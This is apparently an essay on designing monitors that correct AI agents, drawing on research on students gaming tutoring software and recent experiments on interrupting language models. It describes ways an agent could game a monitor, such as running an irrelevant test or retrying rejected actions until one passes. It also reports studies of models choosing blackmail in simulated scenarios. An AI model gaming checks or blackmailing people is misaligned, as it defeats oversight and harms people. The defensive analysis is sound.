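Scooter was an animated character that Baker and colleagues added to the scatterplot tutor. It looked happy while students worked normally. If the detector found harmful gaming, Scooter looked increasingly displeased. If the student still got the answer by gaming, Scooter set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped, and looked angry if the student gamed those too.

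The experiment compared 51 students who had Scooter with 51 who used the tutor without it. Human observers measured the gaming, because the detector controlled Scooter's behaviour and would have given a biased measure of its success. They saw 33% of students gaming without Scooter and 18% with it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Knowing that Scooter was there may have put some students off gaming. But those who did game with Scooter gamed about as much as gamers in the other group, and they did not game less after an angry look or a set of exercises.

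On average, students with Scooter learned no more than those without it. (Vanacore and colleagues credit Scooter with better learning overall, but Koedinger and co-authors, who include Baker, do not.) Still, the third of students who received the most extra exercises began behind their classmates and caught up by the final test. Without Scooter, frequent harmful gamers also began behind, but then fell further behind. It is plausible that the exercises helped, although students did not receive them at random. Students who saw Scooter get angry more often gained no more than others.

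Of two other systems, one reduced gaming and the other improved learning without reducing it. Walonoski and Heffernan displayed graphs of gaming on the student's screen, where the teacher could also see them. Gaming fell and stayed lower in later units without the graphs, but the researchers did not measure learning. Arroyo and colleagues' ProgressTips gave advice on study habits between problems. Students just switched to other kinds of gaming, but they learned more and liked the subject better. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that ProgressTips may have been less disruptive than Scooter, which interrupted as soon as a student had gamed a step. Students generally disliked Scooter, and some complained that it kept them from finishing their problems.

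### Students who don't ask

Many students have the opposite problem and avoid help they need. Roll told Education Week (2011) that after an error, about 25% of students ask for help and the others try again. The share who asked for help never rose above 30%, no matter how many errors a student made in a row. In one of Aleven and Koedinger's studies, when students opened the hints, they went on to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, 82% of the time.

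Language models have not removed the problem. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) offered optional feedback from a language model to college students who were training as tutors. They report that students went without the feedback in a third of the lesson completions where it was offered, either by choice or because the system failed, but their table of counts implies about two-thirds. The feedback produced a reliable gain in two of seven lessons. Stamper and colleagues expect chatbots to make both failures worse, because some students will ask for answers too often and others will avoid help because they fear relying on it.

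A tutor can instead offer help before the student asks. Maniktala and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, used data from earlier students to predict when a student needed help, then gave a partly worked step as an unrequested hint. This is hard to game because students are unlikely to guess what triggers a hint, would have to make useless moves to get one on purpose, and must still finish the step themselves. Students with these adaptive hints made fewer quick, inefficient steps than a control group and were less likely to ask for further hints without stopping to think.

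### Gaming and the design of a monitor

Students' habits suggest where to look for agents gaming a monitor, though they don't prove that agents will do so. The designers of the Cognitive Tutor wanted students to learn, but the software could observe only their answers. Answers served as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for knowledge, and students could produce them without learning. Baker and colleagues saw that their proposed "effort meter", which teachers could use in grading, would have the same weakness, since students might make the software register effort they weren't making.

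A monitor that rejects any patch the agent has not tested relies on a proxy too. The agent repairing `refunds.py` could satisfy it by running a test unrelated to tax. A better rule would require a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, because an irrelevant test would give the same result on both. Replacement corrections also make guessing possible. If the monitor rejects each bad proposal immediately and allows unlimited retries, the agent can vary its action until one gets through, perhaps only because the monitor doesn't check for what is wrong with it. The monitor should call a human after a few rejections.

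When a monitor catches an agent skipping work, it can criticise the shortcut or require the work. Scooter did both, showing anger and giving exercises, but only the exercises were associated with better learning. An agent would benefit in the current run, because the result depends on the skipped work. The message should therefore require that work, for example "Refund an order that includes tax and check the total."

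The Help Tutor would have looked like a success if its designers had measured only how well students followed its rules. An agent monitor could look successful too if its messages stopped agents from rereading files but did not help them finish more tasks. Comparing runs with and without the monitor would reveal this only if the designer scored the results independently of the monitor's rules. Showing that flagged runs fail more often isn't enough, because the Help Tutor's rules also predicted learning before anyone tried to enforce them.

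A detector also needs retesting as the behaviour it watches changes. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues note that each new group of students may develop its own strategies. A new version of an agent's model could do the same. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues examine whether gaming detectors still work a decade after they were built. Vanacore and colleagues chose simple rules partly because earlier studies had found that complex detectors deteriorate faster.

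The setting in which a correction is tested also matters. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to, but Baker found that students in classrooms usually started again as soon as the teacher walked away. A designer should therefore check both an agent's next action after a correction and what it does several steps later, when the monitor is no longer giving feedback.

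## An AI teacher interrupting an AI student

Experiments on people can only suggest how a language model will respond to a correction. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, used models as both teacher and student. Their benchmark, INT-BENCH, has 500 pieces of faulty code, 500 competition mathematics problems and 500 brain teasers from a puzzle website. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a small model that answered 43% of the problems correctly by itself, with scores ranging from 70.4% in mathematics to 14.4% on the brain teasers. The teachers are four stronger models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

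The student first solves a problem alone and writes out its reasoning. The software then replays this text 50 characters at a time to the teacher, which has the reference solution throughout. After each piece, the teacher either waits or writes its one message. If the teacher writes it, the software discards the rest of the original reasoning, inserts the message at that point and has the student continue to a new answer.

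In another condition, an "oracle" teacher reads the whole attempt and learns whether the answer was right before deciding whether and where to interrupt. No monitor can do this during a live run, but the oracle condition gives an idea of how much hindsight helps.

### Counting rescued and spoiled answers

Teo and colleagues define an episode as one teacher's pass over one problem. Frequency is the share of episodes in which the teacher interrupts. Relative timing is the fraction of the student's original reasoning that the teacher has seen when it interrupts, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Immediate helpfulness, $H$, is the average score across interrupted episodes. An episode scores +1 if the student's answer is wrong before the message and right after it, −1 if it is right before and wrong after, and 0 otherwise. Generalisation, $G$, uses the same scoring on a new problem that needs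 the same skill, comparing the student's answer when its prompt contains only the new problem with its answer when the prompt also contains the earlier episode.

In 100 interrupted episodes, the ordinary teachers rescued 25.5 answers on average, spoiled 5.4 and made no difference to the other 69.1. Therefore

$$H = \frac{25.5 \times (+1) + 5.4 \times (-1) + 69.1 \times 0}{100} \approx 0.20.$$

| | Ordinary teacher | Oracle teacher |
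|---|---|---|
| Episodes interrupted | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of interruption | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Answers rescued per 100 interruptions | 25.5 | about 31 |
| Answers spoiled per 100 interruptions | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| $H$ | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Net gain per 100 problems | about 18 | about 16 |

The last row multiplies frequency by $H$ and shows that the two kinds of teacher raised the student's score by about the same amount over all the problems. The oracle looks much better on $H$ alone because $H$ excludes problems where the teacher doesn't interrupt. The oracle's figure is rougher, since Teo and colleagues had to drop 23% of its interruptions, mostly because they couldn't locate the intended point in the text. Hindsight let the oracle achieve a similar gain with 40% fewer interruptions and far fewer spoiled answers.

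The oracle's messages do not seem to have been better than the ordinary teachers'. The oracle interrupted fewer than 3% of the attempts that would have succeeded, so it had few right answers to spoil, but it rescued only about 32% of the failures it interrupted. The ordinary teachers' rates imply that about 38 of every 100 of their interruptions came during attempts that would have succeeded. These teachers therefore turned about 14% of those attempts into failures (5.4 of 38) and rescued about 41% of the attempts that would have failed (25.5 of 62). Perhaps the oracle's later messages left more of the student's mistaken reasoning in the prompt, whereas an early message let the student start almost from scratch.

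### Interrupting before there is an error

On the code problems and brain teasers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B nearly always wrote their message after the student's first 50 characters. One brain teaser, "Beetroot", shows a list of words in which BEETROOT gradually turns into YOURSELF, and asks what advice the list contains. After seeing only the beginning of a sentence in which the student described the list, GPT-5.2 told the student to read the first and last words aloud and added that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to".

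The student had not made a mistake yet, so this was a hint given in advance. Many of INT-BENCH's interruptions must also be advance hints, so their success rate is weak evidence of how well a model responds when someone corrects an actual error.

When Teo and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a student's work on a code problem in steps of 300 characters, it interrupted after about 302. Telling it to intervene "only if truly necessary" made no difference, and neither did replacing the student with a stronger model, even GPT-5.2 itself. Gemini 3 Flash was more selective, at least in mathematics, where it interrupted 37% of all attempts and 13% of those that would have succeeded.

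It is therefore safer to have the harness call the teacher model only after something observable has gone wrong, such as a repeated action or a failed test, than to rely on an instruction to be sparing. In a related result, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports that continuous intervention lowered the scores of capable agents that use tools, but their scores rose once a stopping rule handed control back after three repeated choices.

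Training may also give a monitor some of the oracle's selectivity. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a coding-agent monitor trained on hindsight labels. The labels account for whether the agent could recover by itself, so an imperfect step doesn't always call for a message.

### How much the messages gave away

To test how much reasoning the messages left to the student, Teo and colleagues made it answer immediately after reading one, without reasoning further. This should make a message less useful if it is only a hint, and in mathematics it did. On the brain teasers $H$ hardly changed, going from 0.30 to 0.27, and on code it rose from 0.17 to 0.24. Teo and colleagues suggest that the student could often take the solution directly from the message. The rise on code may also mean that a weak student, given a correct fix, sometimes abandoned it after further reasoning.

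Fifty people recruited online also taught the same student on 30 of the brain teasers. More than half had never taught before. Like the models, they had the solution, and half of them saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time. That half interrupted 74% of episodes, on average 74% of the way through. The models interrupted 94% of episodes on the same puzzles, at 24% of the way through.

People also revealed less of the solution. GPT-5.2 sorted the messages by how much of the solution they contained, and found the full solution in 14.2% of the models' messages and 5.4% of the people's. Another 45.1% of the models' messages came close to the solution, compared with 29.7% of the people's. Some people only said that a line of reasoning was wrong, which the models never did. When one student claimed that "brink" has no letter i, a participant wrote, "Brink contains an i. Try again".

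Part of the difference in timing may come from the experiment's setup. A person could press a key to see more text but had to type a message to interrupt, whereas a model had to reply either way and could write a message with little extra effort. The comparison covers only when people interrupted and what they wrote, so it's unclear whether their messages would have corrected more answers.

Models often give too much help in ordinary use too. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to students on a university AI course. More than 95% explained an approach in detail or supplied a complete solution, and only 0.3% were hints. These students had asked for help, and nobody had instructed the model to teach. Still, a designer who uses a general-purpose model as the monitor should expect it to give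 full answers unless the design prevents it.

Those answers may also be wrong. INT-BENCH's teachers had the reference solution, but a monitor watching the refund run would have to work out the fix. Having the answer can make a teacher's feedback much more effective. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave some teacher models the answers to a set of linguistic puzzles and told them not to reveal them. Their students' success within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On mathematics and code, giving teachers the answer or solution helped much less.

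### From a small student to an agent

INT-BENCH has no condition in which the student tries again from the same point without feedback, so some of the 25.5 rescued answers may be due to luck. Cupiał and colleagues measured how much retrying alone helps, using thirteen models as both students and teachers. On olympiad mathematics, students who were told only to revise their wrong answers gained 20.7 percentage points over ten attempts. They gained 36.9 points with the best available teacher. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no feedback, even though the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

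The same experiment suggests that INT-BENCH's numbers may not apply to other agents, because the choice of student explained at least 77% of the variation in gains between pairs of models, and the choice of teacher no more than about 13%. Teo and colleagues tried other students only to see whether this changed how often and when the teacher interrupted.

A stronger agent also has fewer failures to rescue. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the effect of a monitor on the success rate as

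$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d,$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with the monitor, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The monitor helps only if $p$ is greater than $d/(r+d)$. With the ordinary teachers' rates from INT-BENCH, $r = 0.41$ and $d = 0.14$, this threshold is about 25%. The Qwen student failed 57% of the problems, well above it. If the same rates held for an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, interrupting every run would lower its success rate by about three points.

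Vasudev and colleagues tested agents with a critic model that, given one failing run and one successful run, rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the three agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without the critic, and none did better with it. One of them, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% even in the best version of the setup. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that the agents nearly always failed, another agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the critic.

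The monitor warned only that failure was likely, so naming the error might disrupt fewer runs and rescue more. But accurate detection isn't enough. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the monitor to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$ before deploying it.

Unlike the INT-BENCH student, agents also have tools. The student got no sign that its fix was wrong unless the teacher sent one, whereas a coding agent can run the tests. An early message may help an agent less than it helped the student, because the next tool result might have exposed the error anyway.

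### Help that did not carry over

For the transfer test, Teo and colleagues took 100 problems from each domain and had a model write, for each one, a new problem that needed the same skill. The student attempted the new problem with one of three prompts. The first contained only the new problem, the second added the student's unaided attempt at the old one, and the third added the interrupted attempt, including the teacher's message. The second and third also indicated whether the old answer was right.

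With the interrupted attempt in the prompt, $G$ was −0.02 in mathematics, −0.04 on code and +0.04 on brain teasers. With the unaided attempt, it was −0.01, −0.03 and +0.03. None of these values differs reliably from zero, and the teacher's message changed the result by only about one problem in 100. Teo and colleagues suspect that the messages were too specific to the original problem.

The student may be as much of a problem as the messages, because it could "learn" only by finding a useful lesson in a long transcript and applying it immediately. Human pupils can do better with a model's help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which pupils who received support from LearnLM, a model trained for tutoring, had 1.55 times the odds of success on the next topic of pupils who received fixed hints.

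### Sentry and the repairs that worked

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) did get corrections to help with later tasks, by changing what the system keeps and when the agent reads it. Sentry is a monitor that checks each step against the agent's five most recent rounds of reasoning, action and result. If the agent proposes an action the environment cannot execute, Sentry asks for a valid one. If the agent is repeating itself, stalling or relying on something it has not observed, Sentry labels the failure and searches a "playbook" for lessons with matching labels. It then sends the agent a description of the problem and up to five of these lessons.

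Ten rounds later, a verifier that does not see the benchmark's score judges whether the agent has stopped the faulty behaviour and returned to useful work. If it judges that the agent has done both, Sentry condenses the repair into a new lesson, which records the type of failure, the labels used for matching, the pattern that should trigger the lesson and what to do. For example, under one lesson from WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent that repeats a search and gets the same irrelevant results should change one meaningful term in the query. A lesson from the refund run might read, "If a file has not changed since you last read it, write down what you still need before opening it again."

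For both WebShop and Mind2Web Replay, Ji and colleagues built a playbook on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others. In Mind2Web Replay, the agent works through recorded website tasks and can retry after a mistake. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry without a playbook | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Sentry with the playbook from the first 50 tasks | 0.364 | 0.651 |
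| The same, with the whole playbook always in the agent's prompt | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Sentry with a playbook that keeps growing during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The change from the second row to the third is the evidence of transfer, since only the stored lessons differ. The fourth row shows that the same lessons do harm when the agent sees them all the time. Ji and colleagues explain that the agent must then judge at every step whether each lesson applies, and often judges wrongly. In one run with a rival system that always displays its advice, the agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

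Sentry's benefit also depends on intervening only when the agent needs help. In a separate WebShop test, the agent scored 0.170 alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether help was needed, the score fell to 0.136, lower than the agent scored alone.

They also ran a test with a control group, which the refund run lacked. At 200 points where Sentry was about to send guidance on a stalled or poorly grounded run, they copied the agent's state, sent the guidance to one copy and let the other continue unaided. After ten rounds, 60.5% of the guided copies had recovered, compared with 33.5% of the unaided ones, so about a third of these messages went to agents that would have recovered anyway. The guided copy ended with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower score in 25, and the rest tied. Two unaided copies would sometimes differ too, because the model's choices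 are partly random, but chance is unlikely to explain so large an imbalance.

Several differences could explain why Sentry's corrections transferred and INT-BENCH's did not. The INT-BENCH student received the full record of one problem, whether or not the message had worked, while Sentry's agent received short rules from repairs that had passed a check, and only when it was failing in a similar way. The check seems to matter, since storing repairs without it reduced the WebShop score from 0.468 to 0.343. Matching rules to the failure also matters, since choosing them at random reduced the score on the 50 test tasks from 0.50 to 0.33.

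But Sentry's tasks also had more in common with one another. A rule about when to press "Buy Now" applies to every purchase in WebShop, whereas two problems in modular arithmetic may need different ideas. The transfer test used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and took its new tasks from the same benchmark as the old ones.

Transfer between environments is less dependable. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), Kim, Kang and colleagues gave coding agents memories drawn only from other benchmarks. Without memories, an agent based on GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks at least once in three tries. Short general insights raised this to 56.0%, but full records of earlier commands raised it only to 53.4%. Most of the benefit came from working habits such as testing a fix before submitting it, and only 5.5% came from reusing an algorithmic strategy. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026),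 memories from other environments helped agents repair software but made them worse at AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. In *XferAgent* (2026), every competing memory method did worse than no memory on general-assistant tasks with one of the paper's two models.

A lesson that is true when the system stores it can also become false in the next task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the direction of a control reverses from one level to the next. All three runs of the model Opus 5 carried the old direction into the new level and had to correct it there. A check like Sentry's would have approved the original lesson because it worked at that point. The agent would have to test the control again at the start of each level to catch the mistake, so a stored lesson of this kind should describe how to find the direction and leave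 out the direction itself.

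## Where the correction is placed and whether reasoning changes

Whether an agent changes course after a well-timed, accurate correction depends partly on where the harness puts the text. A language model reads a conversation as a series of turns, with markers that show whether the user or the model wrote each one. The marker between the model's own text and a new message from someone else is a turn boundary. If a harness sends "You have opened refunds.py four times" as a user message, a turn boundary separates the sentence from the agent's own text, but nothing separates them if the harness writes it into the agent's unfinished reasoning.

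### The same words in two places

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, compared the two placements on competition mathematics. They took failed attempts by a small model, Qwen3-4B, and cut each one at ten evenly spaced points. At each cut they deleted the rest of the attempt, inserted a short text and let the model continue. Let $q$ be the question, $o_{<t}$ the model's reasoning up to the cut, and $c$ the inserted text. If $U$ stands for a user turn and $A$ for a turn by the model, the two inputs are

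$$C_{\text{inline}} = U(q)\;A(o_{<t},\, c,\, \ldots)$$

$$C_{\text{turn}} = U(q)\;A(o_{<t})\;U(c)\;A(\ldots)$$

where the dots mark the place at which the model resumes writing. In the inline version, the model continues the turn it was already in. In the other version, the software closes that turn, adds $c$ as a new user message and opens a fresh turn for the model.

Inserting text inline made almost no difference to how often the model succeeded, whether the text was "Wait", "turtle" or an instruction to solve the problem differently. The model succeeded substantially more often when the same texts came as user turns. On one geometry problem, Qwen3-4B kept rechecking its reading of the question. After an inline "Resolve this concisely." it went back to rechecking and got the answer wrong, but after the same words in a user turn it worked through the problem again and got it right. Jeon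 and colleagues suggest that a few inline words after a long stretch of the model's own text look like more of its reasoning, whereas a user turn looks like an instruction from outside.

### Learning where to cut

The point of the cut mattered too. The model could often reach the right answer from an early part of a failed attempt, but in the attempts that Jeon and colleagues illustrate, its chances then dropped sharply and stayed low. They therefore built a system, UPTURN, that learns where to cut. A small language model with fixed weights reads the question and the failed attempt, and a network with only 130,000 trainable parameters gives each paragraph break $t$ a score $f(t)$. The probability of cutting there is

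$$\pi(t) = \frac{e^{f(t)}}{\sum_{t'} e^{f(t')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the paragraph breaks in the attempt.

During training, UPTURN samples eight cuts in the same failed attempt, and the solver writes eight continuations from each. The reward for a cut is the share of its continuations that end in the right answer, minus the average share for all eight cuts. If six of the eight continuations from one cut are right and the average is three, that cut's reward is $6/8 - 3/8 = 0.375$, and UPTURN becomes more likely to choose it. This training doesn't require anyone to label the step where the reasoning went wrong.

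At test time, a second small network estimates which attempts are wrong. UPTURN cuts each attempt flagged as wrong at the highest-scoring break, adds "Resolve this concisely." as a user turn, and has the model finish once more. Across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, the mean share of correct attempts rose from 37.1% to 55.3%.

Part of this gain of 18.2 points comes from a second try at attempts that were probably wrong, but the user turn and the learned cut each add to it. To test the cut, Jeon and colleagues compared it with three other ways to redo the same attempts. They put the user turn at a random paragraph break, put it at the start so that no reasoning was kept, or had the model solve the problem again from scratch. The learned cut did best. To test the placement, they trained a separate cutting policy for inline insertion. Inline insertion then improved accuracy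 too, but for every model the improvement was smaller than with the user turn.

The content of the message seems to matter less than its placement. In a further test with three models, a user turn that was empty or contained only "Turtle" gave better results than no correction, though the original instruction worked best.

A message that contains so little information is also unlikely to mislead. When Jeon and colleagues corrected every attempt, including those that looked right, mean accuracy was 55.2%, almost the same as when they corrected only the suspicious ones. The more revealing messages in INT-BENCH caused some attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. UPTURN can still lower accuracy where most answers are already right. On an easier set, it lowered one model's accuracy by five points when that model had already revised its answers by another method.

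### Running out of room

Much of UPTURN's gain seems to come from helping models finish within the token limit. The main test limited each attempt to 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B averaged about 7,670 on one set of problems, so many attempts must have hit the limit before the model gave an answer. When Jeon and colleagues raised the limit, UPTURN's advantage shrank.

| Model | 32 uncorrected attempts | 16 attempts with UPTURN | Gain in points | Gain at twice the limit | Gain at three times the limit |
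|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 56.2% | 14.1 | 5.3 | None |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 58.3% | 16.9 | 5.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 49.5% | 30.3 | 18.2 | 7.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 45.7% | 57.2% | 11.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

The DeepSeek model gained the most, but skipping a second long deliberation may have contributed as much to its gain as the user turn did. The text that UPTURN inserted for this model included an empty reasoning block after the user's message, which probably led the model to write out a solution without deliberating at length again.

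This makes UPTURN most relevant to an agent going in circles with a limited budget, like the one that keeps opening `refunds.py`. It is weaker evidence about an agent that confidently believes something false about tax. Cutting is also harder in an agent's run than in a mathematics problem. The harness could easily remove three useless readings of a file from the agent's input, but if the agent had edited files after the point where the cut begins, the harness would have to restore those too. Jeon and colleagues did not test tool use.

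### Interrupting with a new fact

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that seems at first to contradict UPTURN. The researchers altered a detail in each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, let a model start reasoning, and supplied the right detail partway through. In the altered version of one problem, a jury scores bands from 0 to $y$, and the update corrects the minimum to 1. A model that ignores the update gets the answer wrong.

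Models often ignored the update, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when it came late. Wu and colleagues call the most common failure "self-doubt". The model's reasoning mentions that the update conflicts with the original problem and expresses doubt about which is correct, and the model then continues with the original. This happened even though the system prompt included a warning that the user might send updates.

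Wu and colleagues put most of their updates inside the model's reasoning. These updates worked better when followed by a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." The added sentences removed the problem on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. Models did slightly worse with updates sent as user turns than with these added sentences, but better than with plain inline updates.

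The two experiments are most alike without the added sentences, and in that condition a user turn works better than inline text in both. The added sentences probably make up for the missing turn boundary, because the model learns from them who sent the update and that it should act on it. A monitor's designer could also state where a correction comes from when sending it in a user turn. Unfortunately, an attacker could write the same words, so any channel that the agent trusts is also a security risk.

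Other differences may have made user turns look worse in Wu and colleagues' test. Two of their models, Qwen3 and Magistral, often broke the expected format after a user turn, and their scores stayed low even when the researchers accepted correct answers in any format. Jeon and colleagues got good results from user turns with Qwen3 models, so the details of the format may matter. The messages also differed in whether the model had to believe something new. An update about a jury's scores helps only if the model accepts it over the original problem, whereas "Resolve this concisely." requires no new belief.

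Wu and colleagues also told models to hurry, with messages such as "Please answer faster". Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones, often because the model abandoned its reasoning almost immediately. UPTURN's similar instruction helped when attempts were running out of tokens. A monitor should probably ask an agent to be brief only when the agent is short of steps or tokens, because otherwise the request may cut off useful work.

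Most developers cannot insert a correction into a model's reasoning while it is under way. Proprietary models' interfaces don't allow it, so Wu and colleagues could not run their main test on those models. A harness built on such a model must instead put the correction in a user message, a tool result or something similar.

### A changed choice and a changed outcome

Inline text can have a strong effect if the model has to act on it immediately. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They stopped its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose one of four directions, and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then repeated this with an added sentence, written as if the model were double-checking itself, stating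 that its second most probable direction was correct.

| Probability of the move the model later made | Share of cases in which it switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Under 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the suggestion's effect came from its content. The suggestion had less effect later in the reasoning, partly because the model was usually more confident by then. In half of its decisions, the model's preferred move stopped changing before the midpoint of the reasoning. A monitor that waits for the agent to finish thinking may therefore be trying to change a choice that the agent settled on much earlier.

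These switches show how easily an extra sentence can sway the model, but not that it improved the model's choices. At 76.7% of the points Okcu and colleagues measured, the model's preferred move was already one of the best available, so many of the switches were probably for the worse. The model also had to choose a move right after the extra sentence, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through further reasoning.

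In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning and let the models continue from there. They used simulated scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone, and tried to prevent this with sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote some of the sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. The blackmail rate hardly changed. Yet in 64.7% of cases, the plan shifted in the text right after a sentence the researchers had written. The models apparently changed direction briefly and then returned to their earlier plan.

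Macar and colleagues had more success with sentences the model generated itself than with handwritten ones. They sampled many continuations from the same point in its reasoning and chose one that expressed the intended thought. For some kinds of sentence, this eliminated blackmail. The chosen sentences fit the surrounding reasoning, whereas models often ignored or quickly overwrote the handwritten ones. The method requires access to the model's reasoning, and it works only if the model would sometimes produce the thought anyway. The researchers didn't try the handwritten sentences as user turns, where they might have lasted longer.

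Their experiments on deleting sentences are relevant to replacement corrections. When they removed a sentence in which the model made its plan, the same idea often reappeared later in the reasoning, and they had to remove it repeatedly before it stopped recurring. Likewise, if a monitor rejects an agent's action, the agent may try the same action again a few steps later, because the reasoning that led to it is still there.

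This tendency to return to an earlier line of thought is useful when the inserted text is wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false mathematical facts, mistaken steps, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs, among other things, into the reasoning of nine open-weight models working on problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered, and the larger ones did best. When a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, one model wrote that it was unrelated to the two-digit number in the problem and continued solving.

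Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt such as "wait". Doubt rose sharply after most insertions and returned to its normal level within about five sentences. Recovering from an irrelevant paragraph more than doubled the length of the remaining reasoning for several models. But when von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, most expressions of doubt disappeared, and the original model then reasoned for less time and made more mistakes. If a harness summarises a long run to save space and the summary leaves out the agent's doubts, the agent might be less likely to catch its own errors.

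All of these models had been reasoning correctly before the tampering, so returning to their own line of thought led to the right answer. For an agent that needs correcting, returning to its earlier reasoning leads back to the mistake. This may be why UPTURN does better when it deletes the later part of a failed attempt. When Okcu and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with text from a different decision, the model tended to choose the move that the text supported, and explicitly telling it to ignore the text changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases. A correction such as "Forget your earlier approach" is therefore unlikely to work well. Naming a better action or removing the misleading text seems more promising.

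Supplying a fact may also fail if the agent already has it. In three cases, the model in Okcu and colleagues' grid chose to walk into a wall, although it answered correctly when they asked separately whether that direction was blocked. These cases are only an illustration, but they qualify the advice from tutoring research to supply the missing knowledge. If the refund agent has already read that prices include tax and still adds tax to refunds, the monitor should tell it which line to change.

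### When a correct message goes unused

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models improve when feedback is nearly ideal. A solver model answered a question. If it was wrong, a feedback model explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given along with a full solution where one existed. The solver then tried again with all its earlier answers and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds. The test covered nine tasks, including mathematics, science and general knowledge, and five versions of Llama and Claude models from 2024 and 2025.

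With good feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy on a set of competition problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the models then levelled off below their target accuracy, which they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. On the competition problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below that target.

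To see why, Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the questions that the two Claude models still got wrong after ten rounds. On four of the tasks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to the solver failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. At least one of the 100% figures is based on few failures, because it comes from a set of only 30 problems, most of which the models had solved by then.

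On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong. Sampling more varied answers helped little by itself. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the solver had already given helped more, though accuracy still fell short of the target. A harness could similarly reject any action that exactly repeats a failed one, since this doesn't depend on the agent taking advice.

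Jiang and colleagues could not explain why models resisted feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no more likely to resist it, which seems to conflict with the grid experiment. But the two studies measured confidence differently. Okcu and colleagues measured the model's preference for one move when they suggested another, whereas Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's confidence over its whole first answer and looked at results several rounds later.

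The models in this test are now old, and newer ones may use feedback better. In the test, Llama 4 Scout gained more from detailed feedback than the older Llama 3.3 did. But Cupiał and colleagues found that gains depended mostly on the student model, so better messages alone may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also found that coding agents in everyday use ignore some of the corrections they receive.

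It's unclear whether a harsher message would make a model more likely to comply. Jeon and colleagues varied the wording of their instruction, and Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt and ethical concern, but neither group compared a neutral correction with a reproachful one. Scooter's angry looks did not seem to help students learn, though that is weak evidence about language models. Until someone tests this directly, there is no good reason for a monitor to scold an agent.

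### Keeping a correction in force

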